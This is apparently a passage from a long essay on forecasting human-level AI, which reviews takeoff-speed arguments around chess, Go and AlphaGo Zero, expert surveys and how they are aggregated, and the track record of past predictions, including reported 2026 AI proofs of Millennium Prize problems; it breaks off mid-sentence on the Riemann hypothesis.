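Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, noted that chess programs had spent about four decades beating increasingly good players, and backgammon programs about two. Translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. Grace argued that a general system would probably not pass through the human range much faster, because combining many slowly improving skills would not produce a sudden rise in overall ability.

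Grace also gave reasons why general AI might cross the human range at a different pace. Each doubling of hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger. By a very rough calculation, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. People's brain sizes have a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about one third, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to about two of intelligence, which would add 300 points in chess according to a published guess. On these figures, a chess program needs 35 to 70 doublings to climb the 2,100 points from beginner to Rybka, while a system that scaled like a brain would need seven. Grace calls the correlations problematic, and a correlation among people does not establish what enlarging a brain would do. Still, the calculation shows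 how some methods could cross the human range faster than others.

A reader commented on Grace's post that a chess champion differs from a beginner in training as well as in intelligence, so most of the 2,100-point gap could come from training. If so, the long time machines took to cross that gap is weak evidence of how far apart average and brilliant minds are. Competitive games may also be a biased sample, since people may choose games in which practice makes a large difference.

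Alexander, who had originally accepted Yudkowsky's argument, found Grace's evidence convincing and tried several ways to reconcile the two.

- Harmful mutations could make people vary a great deal even though their brains share one design. It is easy to make a machine worse by breaking a random part, and this says nothing about how hard the machine is to improve. But Alexander thought this left the much larger gap between mice and people unexplained.
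- Human brains may be badly suited to chess. Alexander compares a weak player to a child who has a powerful computer locked to the game *Minecraft* and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The worst players would then be near the bottom of the possible scale, and programs would spend a long time among human players. This fits the chess record, in which the first complete program was already at beginner level. It fits driving less well, because recognising objects and moving around them is what brains evolved to do, yet self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.
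- A machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range for years. Alexander thought this was partly true but found it surprising that the average should fall there so often.
- The human range may really be wide. If a mouse scored 10 on some scale, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, most of the climb would lie among people.

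Alexander thought the last explanation fitted the data best, though he found it hard to believe. If it were right, AI that improved at a steady rate would cross the range of human ability slowly. But evolution would also have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

The uneven abilities of language models fit the third explanation well. They also expose a weakness in the idea that every mind can be placed on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the awkward position of narrow AI on such a line, below people because of its limited range even though it beats them at its own task. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparently dull to apparently brilliant. He added that this stretch had so far lasted about five years,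 less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

### AlphaGo's jump above the trend

Go programs had improved gradually for decades before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, played at the level of strong amateurs, and AlphaGo played at a professional level. Brundage asked how much of this jump came from better methods.

Hardware explains a large part of AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs. The smallest version DeepMind tested used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. The added hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival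 program had one or two. Brundage concluded that the gain on equal hardware was probably real but much smaller than the reported gain.

Better methods mattered too. AlphaGo's neural networks beat all existing programs even without its tree search. Progress had already sped up before AlphaGo, as other programmers were adding neural networks to their programs. Facebook's program had risen two or three amateur ranks within a few months.

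Experts disagreed about when a machine would beat the best Go players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought it would take another ten years. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take at most five. The most accurate forecast came from the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years. That was two years before the date Grace later chose. Progress slowed after 2011, so the same calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage extended DeepMind's own hardware measurements and found that more thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level.

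If hardware explains much of the jump, AlphaGo is weaker evidence for a sudden breakthrough in methods. But as Brundage noted, it is also evidence that the human range can be narrow when measured in hardware. A project that started ten or twenty years later with the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson about ideas. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go.

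AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps by how many years ahead of the earlier trend they came, so that jumps in different technologies can be compared. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts examined 38 trends that it had picked as likely to contain jumps, and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. Chess ratings and ImageNet error rates had no such jump. Go was not among the trends, so there is no comparable figure for AlphaGo.

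In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander recounts that Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a precedent for sudden progress, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress, cites chess engines. Christiano expects general AI to resemble chess because companies are already working hard to make it useful. If a simple change could make a product ten times better, somebody would probably have made it. Hardly anyone had put that kind of effort into Go before DeepMind started.

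### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, built from many inventions by many firms. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in between a few hours and a few years. They returned to the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero had surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo without training on human games.

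Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, the need for accumulated knowledge and specialised components was supposed to prevent any one system from improving very fast. But AlphaGo Zero was trained without the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and it was both stronger and simpler than its predecessors. It also came from a single laboratory that was far ahead of the others. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far better than any of them in about two years, without AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he replied that people had needed centuries to learn Go under the same favourable conditions.

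Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the economy, not about single tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple tools that are superhuman at something, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of general AI. After an earlier exchange about Go, he had written in *How Different AGI Software* on Overcoming Bias that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference, but that most value comes from many small ones.

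Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a few simple methods could be enough for broad ability. A Go program could not settle this, but language models were a better test. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. They used a simple, standard design and a great deal of compute, and they beat many specialised programs without further training for the task. Broad ability needed much less complexity than Hanson had expected. Yudkowsky's prediction of fast progress has held up less well, because language models have improved over years rather than days or weeks.

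### From games to general ability

The time machines took to pass human players can be measured in years of research or in the training time of a single system. Go programs took more than 30 years to improve from beginner to champion, but AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength in three days. People spent most of those 30 years finding a good method and building fast enough computers, both of which were available when AlphaGo Zero began training. Grace's case histories measure research time, which is the right measure for predicting how long human researchers will take to improve AI. Training time is more relevant to claims about what happens once a suitable method exists.

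Training was this fast because Go has exact rules, quick practice games and clear winners. Most work lacks these, so machines could take longer to pass people there, even with an equally good method. Clear winners also make it much easier to date when a machine passes people. Nobody can say exactly when a machine passes the best hospital manager, and a machine with unusual advantages, such as AlphaStar's speed in combat, might do better than people on one measure and worse on another.

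Progress on some more general tests has been much faster than in chess and Go. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and the company's o3 model scored 75.7% that December. Such benchmarks cover a much narrower range of skill than chess does, from beginner to world champion, because their designers choose tasks that ordinary people can do and current models cannot. But the speed also reflects how much more money, hardware and effort developers now put into AI, so the 49 years that chess took are a poor guide to how long a general system would need.

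## What surveys of experts predict

The forecast that human-level AI is several decades away comes mostly from surveys of AI researchers. In the main surveys from 2012 to 2023, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2061. When the surveys asked about whole occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date fell in the next century. A panel of experts made new forecasts in spring 2026, but these are harder to interpret than they look.

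### Polls up to 2013

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About as many chose 20 years as chose 50, and the largest group chose more than 50. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth meeting, 123 participants estimated the earliest that machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said more than 50 years, and another 41% said never.

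In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe these polls and report a larger one of their own. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" because familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" might have suggested a particular school of thought. They used it in the weaker sense of matching a typical person in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines existing, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science.

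| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

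The overall median was as early as 2040 largely because 42% of the replies came from participants in the AGI conferences. They wanted the field to return to building general AI, so their earlier estimates are not surprising. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050, and Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as "around 2040-2050".

The mean was 2081, four decades later than the median. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers pull up a mean much more than a median. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages.

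The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of this milestone, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Among the most cited authors, the medians were 5% and 50%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions several times since 2016. It invites everyone who published in certain leading conferences or journals in the previous year, so the organisers don't have to judge who is an expert. Its standard for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much higher than Müller and Bostrom's.

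| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June–August 2022 | 738 authors at two conferences | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six conferences and journals | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The predicted date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. The 2023 survey had a wider pool of respondents, but that does not explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to everyone else. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

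Respondents gave the 2047 date in October 2023, before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and before developers released models that reason at length before answering. People still often cite it as the current view of AI researchers, partly because the paper came out in a journal in October 2025. The predicted date had moved by thirteen years in fourteen months, so answers more than three years old are a poor guide to what the same people think today.

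AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) cites the survey in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to show how badly respondents underestimated progress in mathematics.

The 2023 survey also produced an indirect forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues assumed that rate would stay constant and got a median of 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation of labour, which is some evidence that the earlier date fits the researchers' experience better. However, progress in separate areas may not produce a machine that can do everything.

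### How single answers become one year

Each respondent to the HLMI question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Among those asked to name years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. AI Impacts turned each person's three pairs into a smooth curve that rises towards 100% and gives a probability for every future year. It then averaged all the curves year by year. The average reached 50% in 2047, which was neither the most common answer nor the middle one.

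Suppose there are only three experts, with the following probabilities that HLMI will exist by each date.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert B | 6% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Expert C | 0% | 4% | 15% | 24% | 36% |
| Mean | 22% | 38% | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| Median | 6% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 80% |

AI Impacts' method uses the mean and gives 2050, although none of the three experts puts the probability at 50% in that year. The median gives 2060. A third option is to average the years in which the experts' curves reach 50%. If those years are 2028, 2060 and 2500, the average is 2196, because the 2500 answer makes it much later.

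*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey answers. Among people asked for the year by which full automation would have a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was 784,000 years away. Averaging years would therefore be useless, so Adamczewski compared only the mean and median of the probabilities. The mean starts higher, because a few people give large probabilities to early dates. Later it falls below the median, because a few people still give small probabilities to distant dates. With AI Impacts' method, the curve for full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

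Adamczewski preferred to use medians and to combine the answers about tasks with those about occupations. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, so 2073 should not simply replace 2047. But the gap shows that defensible ways of processing the same replies can give dates about 25 years apart.

The choice of curve matters much less. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so cannot always match a respondent's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve had 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

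All of these methods can hide how much the experts disagree. On Adamczewski's combined estimate, a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. For full automation of labour by 2100, the answers form one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so very few experts gave an answer close to the average of around 50%. He recommends quoting a range, such as 2048 to 2103, instead of a single year. The confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their 2023 curve is narrow because many experts responded, which makes the average more certain, and not because the experts agree.

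### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions roughly the same people every month or so, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. It also has a different mix of experts. The 277 who answered *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, and members of the public answer the same questions separately.

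In the wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast when AGI would arrive. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median forecast was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

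It would be easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the second forecast leaves out the cases in which AGI does not arrive this century. To include them, one multiplies the two:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057.

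These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts give AGI before 2100 a chance of 95%, 80% and 30%. If it does arrive by then, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 90%, 10% and 50%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 8% and 15%, with a median of 15%. The calculation would be exact if the experts who thought AGI most likely also expected it soonest. That seems roughly plausible for a real panel, so 40% is a fair but rough estimate.

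The panellists also forecast AGI's arrival only indirectly, by predicting when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that it exists. This lets the organisers settle the question without ruling on the definition themselves, but agreement could come years after the first system that qualifies, especially if experts keep finding occupations in which it falls short. A similar question had already caused confusion. Readers objected to *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers' announcement of the panel, because it presented forecasts of what panellists would say as if they were plain probabilities, and the organisers corrected the wording.

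The standard is also somewhat unclear. The main definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote to the same results describes a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

LEAP's date for even odds of AGI is surprisingly late, about ten years after the AI Impacts date of 2047. LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI, and its panel answered two and a half years after the AI Impacts respondents, during which AI had improved quickly. The later date probably doesn't mean that experts have become more sceptical. More than half of the experts in Wave 2 were economists or think-tank staff, and waiting for a majority to agree could add years.

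LEAP has twice asked its panellists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Meanwhile, AI passed some of the panel's short-range forecasts well ahead of time, as Todd describes.

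The panel has since turned to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 wave, which was about catastrophes and other harms. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, which was about benefits such as longer lives.

Other forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median predicted date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power both had central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues trust the general shift towards earlier dates more than any of the dates, because it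 appears across different methods. They add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts deliberately asks the same thing in different ways, and the differences between the answers are the best evidence against taking its dates literally. In all three surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was more than sixty years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two terms seem to mean nearly the same thing.

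AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the answers can differ without any respondent being inconsistent. But random assignment also means the two groups should have had similar opinions, so the difference comes from something in the questions.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than for full automation of labor. They note that the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the labor question did not. Before answering the labor question, respondents had also estimated when four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and had named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than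 people who have thought about tasks in general. It is unclear which approach produces better forecasts. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity, so the public mostly hears the earlier date.

A second experiment changed only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimated years (for example, "in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half estimated probabilities (for example, "how likely is it within 20 years?"). The first group's combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

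This result is more troubling than the gap between tasks and occupations, because both forms of the question concern exactly the same event, while "every task" and "every occupation" arguably mean slightly different things. Anyone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both forms. The 17-year difference suggests that many respondents did not have a date in mind and worked one out from the numbers they were shown.

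This problem affects changes over time less than it affects the dates themselves, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of question forms in each survey. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. Respondents in 2023 did expect human-level AI sooner than those in 2022, although it remains unclear how soon.

Experienced forecasters' predictions are also sensitive to definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made long-range predictions in 2022. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or that had a comparably profound effect. The second definition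 is stricter, so some difference is reasonable, but reporting only one of these numbers would be very misleading about what superforecasters thought.

### Who answers

Most people AI Impacts contacts do not reply. In 2023 it found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people reached took part. If people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to respond, the combined date will be too early.

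AI Impacts took several steps to reduce selection bias. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot study, it offered payment to one group of about a thousand researchers and not to another, then compared the response rates and offered everyone $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people left when they saw what the questions were about. Only 7.6% had thought extensively about when machines smarter than people would arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample.

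Some groups replied less often than others. According to AI Impacts, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and women were about 66% as likely. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast earlier, whereas most critics suspect that a correction would make it later.

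In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey this large. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but suggested about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers that used similar recruitment got 4%. These comparisons show that the survey was competently run, but not that the other 85% would have given the same answers. The small differences between the groups that AI Impacts could compare are reassuring on that point.

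Which group a survey samples probably affects the results more than who in that group replies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. People at an AI company use the newest models all day and may notice progress early, but many presumably chose to work there because they already expected AI to be important.

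Forecasters' track records have so far done little to settle these disagreements. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. Forecasters who expect the same test scores next year can still interpret those scores differently and disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

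Critics also object that AI researchers have no sound basis for such predictions. Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They note that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, that subject experts have often forecast poorly in other fields, and that the large framing effects make even the combined answers less likely to be accurate. They reply that averages of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and how it has developed. In the *FAQ*, Grace adds that every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need closer study.

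The surveys are good evidence that a large share of AI researchers seriously consider human-level AI possible within a few decades, but weak evidence that it will arrive in any particular decade. Averaging the answers does not cancel out errors that most respondents share, such as a tendency to give later dates when asked about distant years.

### Is human-level AI always 25 years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always a couple of decades away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this on 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Müller and Bostrom mention the same tendency, and their own result of 2040 was just outside that range, at 27 years away in 2013. A date about 20 years ahead is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will hold the forecaster to it because it is so far off.

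Even if more than a third of the predictions fell in that range, most may have fallen outside it. Published predictions are also a biased sample, because somebody who thinks human-level AI is 300 years away has little reason to write about it. The pattern also cannot show that a new forecast is wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2045, someone who predicted in 2025 that it was 20 years away will have been right.

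Surveys, which also reach people who would never have published a prediction, fit the 15-to-25-year pattern less well. At a conference in 2011, the median estimate from 35 participants was 2050, 39 years away. The AI Impacts respondents put HLMI 45 years ahead in 2016, about 37 years ahead in 2022 and 24 years ahead in 2023. The expected wait therefore shrank by 21 years between 2016 and 2023, whereas it would have stayed the same if respondents had merely been repeating a customary interval. The 2023 forecast falls within the range of 15 to 25 years only because respondents had shortened a much longer estimate.

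## How past predictions have turned out

Some predictions of when machines would do particular tasks, such as winning at chess, translating or driving a truck, can already be checked, although a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047 cannot yet be. The founders of AI expected nearly everything too soon. The researchers AI Impacts has surveyed since 2016 erred in both directions, expecting mathematics much too late and some physical work too early.

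### Predictions that came too soon

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then.

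The chess prediction took forty years to come true, if one counts Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. The prediction about a theorem took longer. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, but few people outside the subject had heard of it. The first fairly famous problem settled by a language model was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, in May 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). This was nearly seventy years after the lecture.

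Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

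Newell and Simon knew the technology better than almost anyone. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they had built a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. But when the work grows exponentially with the size of a problem, solving a small problem is weak evidence that a program can solve a slightly larger one. If each chess position has 35 legal moves, looking two moves ahead means examining 1,225 lines of play, and looking six moves ahead means examining about 1.8 billion.

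Some sceptics' predictions were just as inaccurate. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took nineteen.

Bold public predictions about AI still tend to give dates that are too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of them and had settled five by September 2026. One came true when an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. The other four missed their deadlines: that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 it would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and be smarter than any human. These results are not a fair measure of forecasters in general, because the site picks the loudest predictions.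 It also grades a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does.

### The survey task lists

AI Impacts' surveys are a better test because the researchers who answered them didn't choose the tasks. The 2023 survey listed 39 tasks and four occupations. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year if it chose to. Each date below is the year by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible, according to the combined answers. Dates from the 2023 survey are approximate because they are based on the order of the tasks on a chart.

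| Task or occupation | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | What AI does by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | By 2033 | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but slowly | Not done |
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | By 2033 | Chatbots do this in the major languages | Done |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | By 2033 | GPT-4 got the top grade on an advanced US history exam in 2023 | Done |
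| Truck driver | 2027 | Soon after 2033 | Driverless trucks carry freight on a few fixed routes in Texas | Partly done |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | About 2033 | Chatbots serve online customers, but machines cannot run a shop floor | Not done |
| Write a book good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | By 2033 | Models write book-length fiction of disputed quality | Partly done |
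| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | By 2033 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best student scored 90 | Done |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | In 2025 a robot did part of a gallbladder removal unaided, on pig organs | Not done |
| Routinely pose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | About 2060 | Between 2033 and 2047 | Models prove major conjectures, mostly ones that people posed | Partly done |
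| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | After 2047 | AI has settled two Millennium Prize problems | Done |

Several verdicts depend on the exact wording of the task. The translation task sets a standard well below that of a professional translator. A truck that drives itself between two depots does only part of a truck driver's job, which also includes checking the load, dealing with the customer and coping with breakdowns. A place on the bestseller list depends on fame and marketing as well as on the writing.

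The lack of a demonstration is also only weak evidence that a task is infeasible. One task on the list was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself. Few laboratories have a reason to attempt this now that far stronger programs exist, so the task could become feasible without anyone noticing.

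Researchers' revised predictions weren't consistently more accurate than their earlier ones. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys. The dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons also moved later, which looks sensible for truck drivers, given how slowly driverless trucks have spread. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, but by only one year on average, which was far too little for mathematics.

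### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. The second to fall concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the flow carries and stretches itself, which can concentrate motion in ever smaller regions. The term νΔu describes friction, which spreads the motion out again. For about 90 years nobody knew whether friction always keeps a smooth three-dimensional flow smooth, or whether such a flow could "blow up", meaning that after a finite time it develops a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth.

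On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that blow-up can happen. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes the construction. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving while its energy stays finite. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, and its core spins faster as it shrinks.

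Clay's official description has four versions of the problem, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Two say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts. The other two say that solutions can break down if an outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved both of these, but its proof does not settle what happens without an outside force. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the problem, according to Williams.

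The 2023 forecast by Grace and colleagues described the task as solving one of a list of long-standing problems "without more input from humans", so how OpenAI found the proof is important for judging the forecast. On September 1, OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. It began with about 100 agents and increased to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours. The work on Navier–Stokes cost millions of dollars in computing. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the team hadn't expected the model to solve any of the six.

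Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how independent the result was. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's own coding tool. Buckmaster said OpenAI started only after it had received information about their work, and that he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained the model on their sessions. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also presents the result as a major one that came with controversy. The dispute affects who deserves credit and how far the model relied on recent human ideas. It doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, and OpenAI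 published the proof in a form that a computer can check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

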